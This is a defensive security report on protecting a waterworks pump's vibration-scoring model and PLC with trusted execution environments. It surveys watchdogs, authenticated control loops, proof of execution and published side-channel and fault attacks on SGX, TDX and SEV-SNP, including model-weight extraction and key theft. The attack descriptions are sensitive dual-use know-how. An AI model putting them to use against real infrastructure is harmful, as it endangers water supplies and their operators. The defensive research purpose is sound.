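The pump's owner has to assume that scores from an SGX or TDX server will sometimes stop. A watchdog timer can detect this. It restarts whenever a valid, recent score arrives and raises an alarm if it reaches its limit. It has to run in the PLC or the device in front of it, because an intruder could stop or reset a timer on the server.

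A longer time limit on the watchdog reduces false alarms but adds some risk. At 150 ms, one late score would raise an alarm. At 500 ms, four scores in a row could be missing without raising one, but a one-second delay like those in the TDX tests would still trigger it. Since bearings fail slowly, the waterworks could probably allow several seconds, which would prevent most false alarms without adding much risk.

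If a new score doesn't arrive in time, the PLC for this pump should ignore the model, alert the operators and rely on a conventional vibration switch. The switch should have its own sensor and a direct connection to the motor's trip circuit, so that it works even if the server and PLC logic fail. This is better than keeping the last healthy score, which could hide a failing bearing, or stopping the pump at once, which means an intruder could shut down the water supply by stopping the inference program.

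The waterworks might also tighten its protection while the model is unavailable. For example, it could lower the switch's vibration trip limit from 11 to 7 mm per second, slow the pump and require an inspection within a day. A more dangerous process might have to shut down immediately, because running without the model could be worse than an unnecessary stop.

Fixed limits can also protect equipment while the model is running. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) proposed Contego-TEE, which uses a TEE such as TrustZone to check commands against safety rules before they reach an actuator. A rule for the pump could limit motor starts per hour, since repeated starts can overheat a large motor. The limit would still hold if a corrupted model caused repeated false trips and the operators kept restarting the pump.

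## Can protection extend from the sensor to the actuator?

A watchdog detects a missing score but not a false one. If an intruder who controls the edge server falsifies the vibration data on its way into the enclave, or the score on its way out, the PLC keeps a failing pump running even though the enclave ran the model correctly.

One remedy is to authenticate every message between the sensor, the enclave and the actuator, so that the host still carries the messages but cannot change them without being detected. The other is to give the TEE direct control of the hardware that reads the sensor or drives the actuator, so that the data no longer passes through the host.

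### Authenticated messages through an untrusted host

Naseri, Lucia and colleagues (2021), in *On Securing Cloud-Hosted Cyber-Physical Systems Using Trusted Execution Environments*, put the controller for a simulated four-tank water system, a standard test case, into an SGX enclave. Two sensors measure the levels in two of the tanks, and the controller sets the voltages of two pumps ten times a second.

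An encrypted connection alone would not protect this controller from a malicious cloud operator. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but it is slow, supports few operations and can make the data up to 10,000 times larger.

1. Before control starts, the plant attests the enclave and agrees on a session key with it.
2. The plant encrypts each set of level readings with AES-GCM. This method adds a tag, which exposes any change to the message.
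3. The cloud host receives the message and passes it to the enclave.
4. The enclave checks the tag and decrypts the readings.
5. The controller estimates the levels in all four tanks from the two readings and calculates the pump voltages.
6. The enclave encrypts the voltages with a new tag, and the host sends them to the plant.
7. The actuator checks the tag, decrypts the voltages and applies them.

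One pass through the loop took about 905 microseconds of processor time, compared with 479 without SGX. Encryption and decryption took less than 2 microseconds each. Leaving and re-entering the enclave took about 435 microseconds, enough to account for the whole difference. That is about 100 times the upper estimate in the study by Yuhala and colleagues, perhaps partly because Naseri and colleagues timed their code by calling a stopwatch function outside the enclave. The total is less than 1% of the 100 ms between readings, but it excludes network delay, which would probably be far longer if the cloud server were distant.

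The weak point is replay. AES-GCM needs a different starting value, called an initialisation vector (IV), for each message. Naseri and colleagues rely on this to guarantee freshness, but a recorded message keeps its original IV and valid tag, so it will decrypt correctly again unless the receiver tracks which IVs it has accepted. The simplest solution is to use a counter as the IV and reject any message whose number is not higher than the last one accepted. An actuator that has accepted message 5,041 would then ignore a copy of message 4,200.

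If both directions use the same key, each message needs a direction label as well as a counter, or the host could return a sensor reading to the plant as if it were a command. Each restart needs a new session key. Otherwise, if the counter starts again from zero, the receiver would accept old messages, and repeating an IV under the same key can let an attacker forge tags.

A counter shows the order of messages but not their age. With a timestamp, the actuator can reject any command more than, say, 200 ms old, provided the two clocks agree and the intruder cannot change them. The timed random number described earlier for the pump's scores avoids the need for a shared clock. Each command should also include the number of the sensor reading it is based on, so the actuator can tell if the host has been holding back new readings.

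Many industrial sensors cannot authenticate their readings, because they send them as an electrical current along a wire. Another device has to digitise and sign the readings, and the wire leading to that device remains exposed.

### Running the PLC's scan in TrustZone

An intruder who has taken over the PLC can alter the command to the motor even if the score that reaches the PLC is authentic. *On Practicality of Using ARM TrustZone Trusted Execution Environment* (2024) describes two protected PLCs that Li, Mashima and colleagues built on a Raspberry Pi 3B, using the open-source programs OpenPLC and OP-TEE.

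The "minimal" version runs only the control logic in TrustZone's secure world. Ordinary software collects the readings, passes them in through shared memory and sends out the resulting commands. An intruder cannot change the logic but can change all its inputs and outputs, as on the pump's edge server.

The "enhanced" version performs the entire scan in a single call to the secure world. A trusted program there queries the sensors, runs the logic and sends the commands over TLS connections that end inside the secure world. It then copies the latest values to shared memory for display, but never reads from that memory.

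The table gives the average scan time in milliseconds, with the longest of 1,000 scans in brackets.

| Sensor–actuator pairs | Ordinary OpenPLC | Minimal version | Enhanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 (5.0) | 2.9 (4.5) | 9.5 (10.2) |
| 2 | 5.5 (7.8) | 6.6 (8.9) | 17.3 (19.8) |
| 4 | 10.8 (16.7) | 11.0 (16.8) | 32.7 (37.6) |
| 8 | 21.2 (30.3) | 21.6 (31.7) | 63.6 (73.9) |

Switching to the secure world and back takes only 0.28 ms, and the control logic takes about 0.005 ms. Most of the added time comes from network traffic, because OP-TEE has no network driver and passes every packet through a helper program in Linux. The trusted program also has only one thread, so it contacts the devices one after another.

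Li and colleagues consider this practical for small systems, citing a scan time of 20 ms for safety PLCs. With two pairs of devices, the longest scan came within 0.2 ms of that limit. With just one pair, the enhanced version would sometimes exceed the 10 ms cycle of the pump's PLC. A commercial product might be faster, since the team limited the prototype to two processor cores at 600 MHz to imitate a typical PLC.

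The enhanced version still relies on authenticated messages because Linux controls the network hardware. An intruder cannot forge a command but can block all commands by killing the helper program. TrustZone can also reserve a device for the secure world, so that an exception is raised if ordinary software tries to use it. RT-TEE, the real-time system described earlier, protects devices this way. This approach works best for simple hardware, and Li and colleagues left the network drivers in Linux partly because moving a complex driver into the secure world is difficult.

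The operators' display is also unprotected, because the PLC answers requests from the control room through ordinary software. An intruder could show the operators false readings and perhaps lead them to issue a harmful manual command. The design assumes that sensors, actuators and the engineering workstation are trustworthy, although some PLC attacks start at that workstation.

### Checking only some commands

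A smaller change is to leave the controller in ordinary software and have the secure world check its commands before they reach the actuators. Contego-TEE does this. But if the checks take too long, the controller misses its deadline.

Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, tested a small wheeled robot whose controller issues four commands every 200 ms. Checking all four made the task take 261 ms, so their system, SCATE, checks two chosen at random each time. If the selection were fixed, an attacker could learn which commands were never checked and falsify those.

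SCATE chooses the probabilities by treating the problem as a game. The designer gives each command a weight for its importance. The defender picks a set of commands to check, the attacker picks a set to falsify, and a formula scores each combination. The defender gets a large reward if the two sets match and a large penalty if they do not overlap. For a partial overlap, the reward is

reward = (weight of the checked commands) / (weight of all commands in either set)

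Suppose three commands have weights of 1, 1 and 2. If SCATE checks the second and third while the attacker falsifies the first and second, the defender's reward is (1 + 2)/(1 + 1 + 2), or 0.75. The attacker's gain uses the same formula with the weights of the falsified commands in the numerator, which gives 0.5. SCATE then solves a set of linear optimisation problems to find the probabilities that are best for the defender when the attacker responds to them.

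Hasan and Mohan give an example in which SCATE can check two of three commands each cycle. It checks the first and second in 25% of cycles, the second and third in 25%, and the first and third in 50%. The first and third commands each go unchecked in 25% of cycles, and the second in 50%. Because the total number of checks is fixed, checking one command more often means checking another less often.

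In tests on the robot, a drone controller, a robotic arm and a syringe pump, SCATE checked at most half the commands. SCATE took 1 to 3 cycles on average to detect an attack, and 3 to 12 cycles at the 99th percentile. For the robotic arm, 12 cycles is 3 seconds. SCATE used 30% to 47% less processor time than checking everything.

Hasan and Mohan's claim that SCATE offers similar security to full checking is true only for attacks that need many false commands. If SCATE checks half the commands at random, an attacker who falsifies one command in each of ten cycles has about one chance in 1,000 of escaping notice, but one who needs only a single false command succeeds half the time. On the syringe pump, where one extra dose could be enough to harm a patient, SCATE checked three of seven commands. A single false command would escape notice 57% of the time if each command was equally likely to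 be checked.

The checks are simple rules, such as keeping a motor's speed setting between 70 and 100, so a false command within the permitted range passes even when SCATE checks it.

Selective checking may also be less necessary than these results suggest. Hasan and Mohan measured about 66 ms for each switch to the secure world, while Li and colleagues measured 0.28 ms on similar hardware. Much of the difference may be due to Li and colleagues keeping their session with the secure world open between scans, since opening a session accounted for most of the delay that Babar and Hasan measured. At 0.28 ms per switch, the robot could check all four commands in little more than a millisecond plus the time for the checks themselves. The pump has only one critical command, the trip, and its PLC should check it every time.

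### Proving that the model ran

Small microcontrollers could take the edge server out of the path. A chip on the bearing housing could read the accelerometer, run the model and send the PLC a score with evidence of how the score was computed. Attestation alone would not be enough, because it shows which program is on the chip but not whether a particular score came from that program.

Proof of execution fills this gap. The verifier sends a challenge and names a function to run. The chip's trusted code runs the function from its proper starting point to its end and stops if anything interferes. It signs a statement only after the function finishes, and that statement links the challenge to the function's code, input and output. If the function includes the code that reads the sensor, the evidence covers the data from the moment the chip digitises it.

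*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) applies this to neural networks on a microcontroller with TrustZone-M, the version of TrustZone for small chips. The test board reserves 64 KB of working memory for the secure world, but the image classifier being tested needs 76 KB. Running the network there would also put a large, complex inference library beside the chip's secret keys, where a bug in the library could expose them.

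VECODI therefore adds a third runtime environment, called Shangri-La, between the normal and secure worlds. It occupies ordinary memory, but the secure world controls access to it.

1. The secure world locks the memory that holds the inference code and model, after comparing their hash with the approved one. It also decrypts any secret part of the model.
2. An authorised user sends a signed request with a number higher than the last. The secure world checks the signature, the number and how many runs the user has left.
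3. The secure world turns off interrupts, unlocks the memory and starts the inference code. The chip has a single core, so no other program can run while the memory is unlocked.
4. The code reads the sensor, runs the network and returns the result to the secure world.
5. The secure world erases the temporary data, locks the memory again, turns interrupts back on and signs the proof.

The proof links the inference code, the model's identity, the request number, any public settings, the result and the model provider's public key. It does not contain the sensor data, but it shows the verifier that approved code read the sensor directly. A camera could therefore prove its classification without revealing the image.

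Kiri and colleagues compared VECODI with a design that runs everything in the secure world. VECODI reduced the trusted code there from 34,865 lines to 1,523, or by 95.64%. Even with this reduction, the inference library must be correct for the score to be correct. A flaw in the library can no longer expose the secure world's keys, but it can still let an attacker falsify a result.

The team measured VECODI's speed against a version in ordinary memory, because the full secure-world version did not fit. VECODI added 0.83 ms (0.07%) to a run of 1,160.93 ms. Signing the proof took another 230.38 ms, but the comparison version would also need a signature to authenticate its output. A plant that currently uses unsigned results would have to accept both delays.

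Signing alone takes more than twice the 100 ms between the pump's scores. Kiri and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the signing time per result. The chip could process several readings and sign all the results together, although the first result would then wait for the last. Or it could use a secret key shared with the verifier, which is faster, but anyone who can check such a proof can also forge one.

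The request number stops malware from running an old request again, and a verifier who knows the latest number can reject an old proof. As with the water tanks, the number does not show how old a request is. Malware on the pump's chip could hold a request until the motor was running slowly and the bearing seemed quieter, then let the inference run. To prevent this, the PLC would need to time each exchange and reject late answers.

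VECODI's threat model excludes denial of service, physical side channels, fault injection and invasive changes to the hardware. It also assumes that the secure world has no vulnerabilities and that the model provider wrote the inference code correctly. The team tried to read the protected model, overwrite the protected code, replay a request, exceed the permitted number of runs and forge the link between a session and its model. VECODI blocked every attempt, but the team ran only one test of each kind. The tests also do not cover physical attacks that a contractor could attempt if left alone with the chip.

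### Proofs that allow interruptions

VECODI keeps interrupts off while the network runs, which took up to about 1.16 seconds in the tests. The chip can do nothing else during that time, so it could not also control a valve every 10 ms.

*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents PEARTS, which is designed to allow interruptions while preserving the proof of execution. It runs alongside FreeRTOS, a widely used real-time operating system for microcontrollers, and requires no changes to it. FreeRTOS usually gives every task the same access to memory, so one compromised task can alter another's data.

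PEARTS places the function and its data in a separate region of memory. When FreeRTOS needs the processor for another task, the secure world saves the point where the function stopped, locks the region, and lets the other task run. Afterwards it unlocks the region and resumes the function from the saved point. It also tracks the devices the function uses, such as a sensor port.

If another task tries to use the locked memory or one of those devices, PEARTS records the attempt and then allows it, because the task might be urgent and blocking it could be more dangerous than losing one proof. The signed report lists every such attempt, and the verifier can reject the result.

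The report also lists the cause and time of every interruption, using a clock that only the secure world can set. If the function is set to sleep for 10 seconds and FreeRTOS wakes it after 30, the verifier can see the delay. For the pump, the PLC could reject a score if the chip paused too long while collecting vibration data, since a gap in the samples could hide the bearing's characteristic frequency.

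PEARTS detects interference but does not prevent it, so a compromised FreeRTOS can still keep the function from running. A chip that must keep working under attack also needs a trusted scheduler like the one in RT-TEE.

### Tracing a command back to its reading

A proof of execution covers one calculation on one device. But if the pump trips, an engineer may want to know which score caused the trip, which version of the model produced the score and which vibration data went into it. A record of these facts is called output lineage.

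The devices can build it from signed records that each contain a hash of the one before:

reading record = Sign_sensor(time, H(vibration data))

score record = Sign_enclave(H(reading record), model hash, score)

command record = Sign_PLC(H(score record), command)

The engineer can start from the command, work back to the reading, and check each signature. If someone swapped the reading or the score, the hashes will not match. The same records could help the waterworks find every score from a model version later found to be faulty.

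At 200 bytes each, the pump's reading and score records would take up about 350 MB a day, not counting the vibration data. They need consecutive numbers so that a deleted record leaves a visible gap, and a copy on another machine so that an intruder cannot simply remove the most recent ones. Lineage helps to explain a false command afterwards, but the PLC has to check the records before it acts if they are to stop one.

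### Heat, vibration and broken relays

All these methods protect data only after a sensor has produced it. Joia Neto and colleagues point out that a program that measures temperature should give a different reading when the temperature changes. Their proof cannot show whether the process is hot or someone has warmed the thermometer with a heat gun.

The pump's accelerometer has the same weakness. A contractor could clamp a small vibrating motor to the bearing housing. The sensor would measure real vibration, and the approved model would calculate a high score. The PLC would then trip a healthy pump even though every signature, counter and proof was valid.

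A second measurement of a different kind makes this harder. A failing bearing usually gets hotter as well as vibrating more, so the waterworks could check whether the vibration score is consistent with the bearing's temperature. An attacker who can reach both sensors could still falsify both readings. Li and colleagues note that checks based on a plant's physics could run in the secure world, but would add to the code that the owner has to trust.

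The actuator end of the path has a similar gap. The PLC can issue a correct trip command, but the motor will keep running if the relay's contacts have welded together or someone has wired around them. A current sensor on the motor's supply cable would reveal this. If the current has not dropped within a second of the trip, a separate circuit can open the main breaker.

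## What can side channels reveal about an enclave?

The signatures that connect the pump's sensor, enclave and PLC only work while their keys stay secret. A side channel can expose those keys. It leaks information through timing, memory access patterns, power use or encrypted memory traffic, even when the enclave is working correctly. Watching an enclave does not alter its results, but it can give an attacker information that makes tampering possible. A copy of the model helps an attacker design inputs that fool it, and a stolen attestation key lets a fake enclave pass as a genuine one.

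### When the observer controls the machine

Most side-channel attackers run a program on the same computer as their victim. They have to guess when the victim is running, and other programs disturb their measurements. An intruder who controls the edge server's kernel, however, can keep other programs off the enclave's processor core, run the model repeatedly and choose when to interrupt it.

*Improving Side-Channel Protections for Intel TDX* (Black Hat Europe, 2024) describes single-stepping, in which a hostile operating system uses a timer to interrupt a TEE after each instruction. The processor still hides the registers, and the calculation still resumes correctly. But the attacker can time each instruction separately, so small timing differences are no longer lost among millions of other instructions.

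Intel built a countermeasure into TDX that switches to a prevention mode when it detects signs of single-stepping. *TDXdown* found flaws in this countermeasure. According to heise online's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions*, the researchers got around it by lowering the processor's frequency. Intel fixed one of the two vulnerabilities in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, but the other requires changes to the applications.

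*TDXploit* then defeated the improved version. The attacker uses a second trust domain to infer the countermeasure's internal state and predict its behavior. Single-stepping became more than 99.99% accurate, higher than without the countermeasure.

TDXploit takes 3.7 ms per step, so it could step through only about 27 instructions in the 100 ms between the pump's scores. Stepping through a whole inference would stop the scores and trigger the watchdog. An intruder could avoid this by stepping through a short part of each inference, or by waiting for maintenance work, when nobody expects a score.

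### Five ways to observe an enclave

The kernel manages the page tables even for memory it cannot read. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* explains the controlled-channel attack, which researchers proposed in 2015. A hostile operating system marks an enclave's pages as missing, so the enclave's next access to one causes a page fault. The fault reveals which page the enclave needed, but not the page's contents. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) used memory-access traces of this kind to recover a neural network's weights and biases from SGX.

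Caches can leak information because programs share them. A cache keeps recently used data close to the processor, where it is faster to read. An attacker can fill part of the cache with their own data, let the enclave run, and then time how long that data takes to read back. A slow read suggests that the enclave used that part of the cache. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Cache Telepathy, that inferred the sizes of a network's matrices from its cache use. That attack was not designed for TEEs, and newer Xeon caches make it less effective. However, *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that cache contention and page faults can still reveal secrets from TDX virtual machines.

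Foreshadow, which two research teams found independently in 2018, exploited speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by starting work before establishing whether it is needed or permitted. If it isn't, the processor discards the results, but traces can remain in the cache. On many Intel processors, this work could briefly use enclave data in the level 1 cache before the permission check took effect. The researchers extracted the keys behind SGX attestation, showing that an attacker who could read secrets could also undermine proof of integrity. Intel issued updates and changed later processors. AMD processors were not affected.

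A processor's power consumption varies with the data it handles, and software can read the power consumption of Intel processors. Park and colleagues report that Zhang, Ding and Fei used these readings in 2023 to extract parameters from neural networks running in SGX. The attack worked only on models that use ReLU. Microcode updates now obscure the readings when SGX is on.

Encrypted memory traffic can leak information without anyone breaking the encryption. With server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If the 52 from the earlier toy cipher appears twice in a row, an observer who cannot decrypt it still knows that the score has not changed. Early SGX prevents this with a write counter. HyperTheft, described below, used such repetitions to copy neural networks.

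### What a neural network leaks

A dense layer performs the same multiplications in the same order whether the bearing is healthy or damaged. Its memory accesses therefore reveal the layer's size but almost nothing about the vibration data.

Park and colleagues recovered the architectures of neural networks running in SGX by single-stepping their execution. Their method uses the timing of successive instructions to identify which functions ran, then uses those functions to infer the type and size of each layer. On average, it correctly recovered 93.6% to 97.3% of a model's architectural details, depending on the software library. With two of the three libraries, it correctly identified the number and types of layers in all 100 test models. The attacker needs to know which library and program the enclave uses, but does not need physical access.

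Sparse operations save time by skipping zeros, so their memory accesses can show where the zeros are. If the zeros are in the input, this reveals part of it. A decision tree reveals more because the result of each test determines which part of the tree is read next. Suppose a tree first tests whether vibration is above 4 mm per second and then whether the bearing is hotter than 70°C. If the branches are on different memory pages, an intruder can learn both results. This could undo some of the benefit of encrypting the sensor data, since the intruder would learn when the bearing starts to fail and could begin blocking scores then.

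Dense networks can leak more than their architecture. Some activation functions, the non-linear functions between layers, use different code or data depending on the number they receive. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* found that such functions are widespread in popular machine-learning frameworks and the mathematics libraries they use.

A network with one input shows how this exposes weights. Let z = wx + b, and suppose the activation function's code visibly changes path at z = 1 and z = 3. If this happens when x is 4 and 8, then

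4w + b = 1 and 8w + b = 3

so w is 0.5 and b is −1. A real network has many more unknowns and requires many more measurements. The attacker also has to choose the inputs, so the attack would be harder on the pump if the enclave accepted only signed sensor readings.

### Copying a model from encrypted traffic

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that ciphertext can reveal what a network does even if its code always follows the same path. For example, a layer might add up its products one at a time, writing the running total to the same address after each addition. When a product is zero, the total stays the same and so does its ciphertext. Other intermediate results repeat too, and the pattern of repetitions depends partly on the weights.

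These repetitions contain too little information to recover every weight, and a few wrong weights can ruin a network. HyperTheft therefore generates different weights that do the same job. The team first trained 40,000 small networks on one simple task and found that the accurate ones had widely varying weights, so an attacker does not need the originals.

HyperTheft uses a hyper-network, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The attacker trains it on their own models and data, then gives it the pattern of repetitions from the victim's model. One run is enough to copy a model that outputs a number or chooses between two classes, but a classifier with more classes takes at least one run per class. The attacker needs to know only the general type of input, such as chest X-rays, and whether the model outputs a class or a number.

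The team generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, with accuracies between 77% and 97%. These are accurate enough to be useful to an attacker, but a set near 77% would make a poor copy of a fault detector, since a model that labelled every bearing healthy could be more accurate. The team also used the copied weights for bit-flip attacks. HyperTheft only analyses the traffic and relies on existing tools to collect it.

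Researchers disagree mainly about which TEEs are exposed. Park and colleagues consider HyperTheft limited to AMD, where a hostile host could read encrypted memory through software, and note that a microcode patch can block this. Yuan and colleagues argue that it applies to any TEE with deterministic encryption if the attacker can watch the memory bus. Later attacks support Yuan and colleagues' view for server SGX and TDX, but only for attackers with physical access. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *CipherSteal* that the leak can also expose a network's inputs.

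### From a stolen model to a false score

An attacker with a copy of a model can test adversarial inputs on it without triggering alarms. Inputs that fool the copy often fool the original. Park and colleagues tested this with 500 images of clothing and found that knowing the architecture alone helped. Adversarial images designed with their reconstructed model fooled one network 57.8% of the time, compared with 34% for the best alternative. For a second network, the figures were 83.4% and 46.3%.

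A closer copy of a model can produce adversarial examples that transfer to the original more often. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) used side channels to help copy models. They report that 95.8% and 96.7% of their adversarial examples transferred to the originals.

For the pump, a stolen model is probably a smaller danger than a false signature. An intruder who can replay old sensor data does not need a copy of the model. If the sensor signs its readings, the attacker has to change the vibration itself, and producing a precise adversarial signal that way would be much harder than changing pixels in an image file. A stolen model would be more useful against a camera that inspects products, because an attacker could print a misleading pattern on the packaging.

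### From a stolen key to a fake enclave

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can get false scores accepted without fooling the model. As in the diversion attack described earlier, the attacker forges a quote with the approved MRENCLAVE.

Two attacks from autumn 2025 made such forgeries much cheaper. WireTap used an interposer on DDR4 memory to break server SGX. TEE.fail, released in October, did the same on the newer DDR5 memory and also broke TDX. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. The attacker also needs control of the operating system. (Battering RAM and DDRop go further and change what a TEE computes.)

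TEE.fail exploits the repeated ciphertext. When Intel's provisioning enclave signs data, its code looks up values in a small table according to the digits of a secret number. The encrypted traffic shows which entries it reads, which reveals the digits. One signing operation was enough to recover a key that Intel uses to certify a machine's attestation keys. The machine was fully up to date, so attestation still classified it as trustworthy. SGX and TDX both depend on this key, so the team could use it to sign reports for either one without running any TEE.

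The consequences extend to GPUs because NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on the processor's TEE. Chuang and colleagues presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own and ran programs without protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. A waterworks that used a confidential GPU to analyse data from many pumps could receive valid evidence for a model that never ran on that GPU.

On AMD, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine, but did not extract an attestation key. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but someone watching the memory bus can still see it. For the pump, a stolen score-signing key would be as damaging as a stolen attestation key, because the attacker could forge scores without attacking attestation.

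### AMD's root seed

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret that SEV-SNP attestation depends on from EPYC Milan, the first AMD server generation with SEV-SNP. Their attack is mainly a firmware exploit, but one of its two methods for recovering the secret uses a side channel.

AMD derives each machine's attestation key from a root seed stored in the chip and from the version of its firmware. In simplified form, the chip calculates a chain of secrets

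s_(i−1) = H(s_i)

starting with the root seed as s_255. Firmware version 10 receives a key based on s_10. It can calculate s_9 and earlier secrets, but not s_11, because the hash H cannot be reversed. A flaw in old firmware should therefore never let anyone forge a report from newer firmware. But an attacker who has the root seed can calculate the whole chain.

Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's secure processor. They then found that the circuits holding the root seed were protected against reading but not properly against writing, and used this to extract the seed. The attacker must have full control of the host and be able to replace its firmware. This is sometimes possible over a network through the server's remote-management controller, so an intruder could do it without entering the pumping station.

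AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack first requires an exploit of the flaw it had already disclosed. But an intruder can still reinstall the old firmware on a Milan server, extract the seed and sign a report that shows the latest version, so the waterworks cannot tell from the report whether the server is up to date. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so their work does not show that later generations have the same weakness.

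### The cost of reducing leaks

Data-independent code performs the same steps and reads the same addresses for every input. For a decision tree with ten levels of questions, this means answering all 1,023 questions instead of ten, but a small tree would still be fast enough for the pump. Most of a dense network's work is already data-independent, so developers mainly need to replace the activation functions that leak.

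Constant-time code does not hide the model's architecture or stop ciphertext leaks. TEE.fail attacked OpenSSL code that was designed to run in constant time. A comment on Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* quotes a suggestion to store a changing 64-bit counter with every 64 bits of data, so that equal values no longer produce equal ciphertext. This would double the memory needed for the protected data.

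Updates can fix some flaws without changes to the model, if the plant installs them. But they cannot fix deterministic encryption on current Intel processors. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change the memory encryption engine.

AEX-Notify makes SGX harder to single-step. It lets an enclave run trusted code after each interruption to prepare the memory pages it will need, which makes the timing of the next steps less predictable. Park and colleagues recommend it as a defense against their attack, but it requires a newer processor instruction and support from the enclave software. Gramine and Occlum, which several of the inference systems described earlier use, did not yet support it.

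Researchers have also proposed new hardware. *KingsGuard* (Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues, 2026) adds a marker bit to each 64-bit piece of data in a RISC-V processor to show whether the data is sensitive. The processor carries the marker through every calculation and blocks sensitive data from leaving the enclave except along approved paths. These changes slowed programs by 5.69% on average and used 10.8% more of the logic on the test chip.

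The team tested KingsGuard on a program that monitors electrical discharges in transformers. They deliberately added a memory bug that leaked unencrypted data, and KingsGuard blocked the leak with a slowdown of 5.55%. KingsGuard addresses bugs in enclave code and leaks through shared registers, but not timing or physical attacks. Adding SassCache, a cache design that makes cache attacks harder, caused another 1.93% slowdown on average. Neither design would help a plant that has to buy ordinary Intel or AMD servers today.

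The waterworks' list of its own processors, suggested earlier as a defence against diversion, would block a key extracted from a second-hand server but not a key extracted from the pump's own server.

### Who is responsible for physical access?

Intel and AMD say that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their products' threat models, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. They hold that customers must trust whoever operates the hardware. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

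Schneier has a point about customers who bought TEEs so they would not have to trust a cloud provider. The vendors' exclusion suits a guarded data centre better than the unstaffed pumping station, where a contractor could fit an interposer during one visit and remove it on the next. The waterworks therefore needs a cabinet alarm and a second person present during maintenance, in addition to locks and tamper seals. If someone opens the cabinet unexpectedly, the waterworks should remove the server from the list of approved processors, because a new quote from that server would not show whether its key had been stolen.

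## Can an attacker change what an enclave computes?

An attacker with a stolen key can sign false scores without running the enclave. Other attacks leave the genuine enclave running but make it calculate the wrong score, which it signs with its own key. The PLC cannot detect this by checking the signature, sequence number and time, because all three are correct. Attackers have compromised enclaves through the enclave's software, the processor, and the server's start-up settings and memory modules.

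### Arithmetic settings left by the host

A processor has settings that control how it rounds numbers and how many digits it keeps. The processor saves and clears these settings when an interrupt pauses an SGX enclave, but when an application calls the enclave, the enclave's runtime has to reset them. The runtime is the layer of code between the enclave's entry point and the developer's program.

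In *Faulty Point Unit*, Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2022) examined seven SGX runtimes and could attack five of them, including Intel's own development kit. The attacker needs no administrator rights, only an ordinary program that can call the enclave. The program changes the processor's floating-point settings just before the call, and the enclave then uses them for its arithmetic.

The damage depends on which part of the processor does the arithmetic. Modern compilers mostly use SSE instructions, and an attacker can change their rounding but not their precision. The older x87 unit, which compilers still use for some high-precision numbers and for old software, also lets the attacker cut the precision from 64 significant bits to 24. In one test, this changed the result of 2.1 × 3.4 from 7.14 to about 7.1399999.

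Alder and colleagues then put a neural network that reads handwritten digits into an enclave and gave it the same 100 images under each setting.

| Arithmetic unit and settings | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| SSE, any rounding | 100 |
| x87, full precision, any rounding | 100 |
| x87, reduced precision, rounding to nearest or up | 4 |
| x87, reduced precision, rounding down or towards zero | 8, with every image classified as a 2 |

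Accuracy collapsed only in a version that the team had deliberately compiled to use x87. Neural networks commonly run with 24 significant bits or fewer, so the cause may have been the JavaScript engine that ran the network, which may depend on higher precision elsewhere.

A related attack marks all the x87 registers as occupied. The enclave's next x87 calculation then produces NaN ("not a number"), and the program keeps running. This could be worse for the pump than an inaccurate score, because under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, testing whether NaN is greater than 0.9 gives "false", so the PLC would never trip the motor. The PLC should accept a score only if a test confirms that it lies between 0 and 1. A test that rejects scores below 0 or above 1 would let NaN through.

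The first patches from Microsoft and Fortanix reset the precision and rounding but did not stop the NaN attack. Alder and colleagues recommended resetting the processor's entire extended state on every call, and six of the seven runtimes had adopted this or an equivalent by the time of publication. The runtime's code is part of the enclave's measurement, so the waterworks can use attestation to refuse an old version.

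The settings can also leak weights. An attacker can make the processor raise an exception when a product becomes too small to store normally, then vary the input to find where the exception starts. In a simple test, 1,040 calls revealed a secret number to within four millionths. In a small network that classifies iris flowers, the attack could recover the size, but not the sign, of 8 of the 16 weights in the first layer. The attacker has to choose the inputs, so cryptographically signed sensor readings would help too.

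### Addresses and replies from the host

Code inside an SGX enclave can write to both the enclave's memory and the application's. Suppose the application tells the pump's enclave where to write the next score. A malicious application could supply the address of the last layer's constant, which is inside the enclave. Outside software cannot change that constant, but the enclave will overwrite it with the score if it doesn't check the address. If the constant is 1.1 and the score is 0.10, the constant falls by 1, which is enough to keep the pump running with a damaged bearing.

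Tools can prevent many of these mistakes. Intel's development kit generates address checks from the developer's annotations, and Fortanix's runtime uses Rust's type system. But Alder and colleagues note that an earlier study of popular runtimes found a wide range of subtle but crucial gaps in such checks.

The kernel can also exploit similar mistakes through its replies to the enclave's requests, which is known as an Iago attack. For example, the enclave might request up to 400 bytes of vibration data and set aside 400 bytes of memory to hold it. A malicious kernel could then return a byte count of 4,000. If the enclave copies that many bytes, the extra 3,600 overwrite whatever comes next in its memory, perhaps the model's weights.

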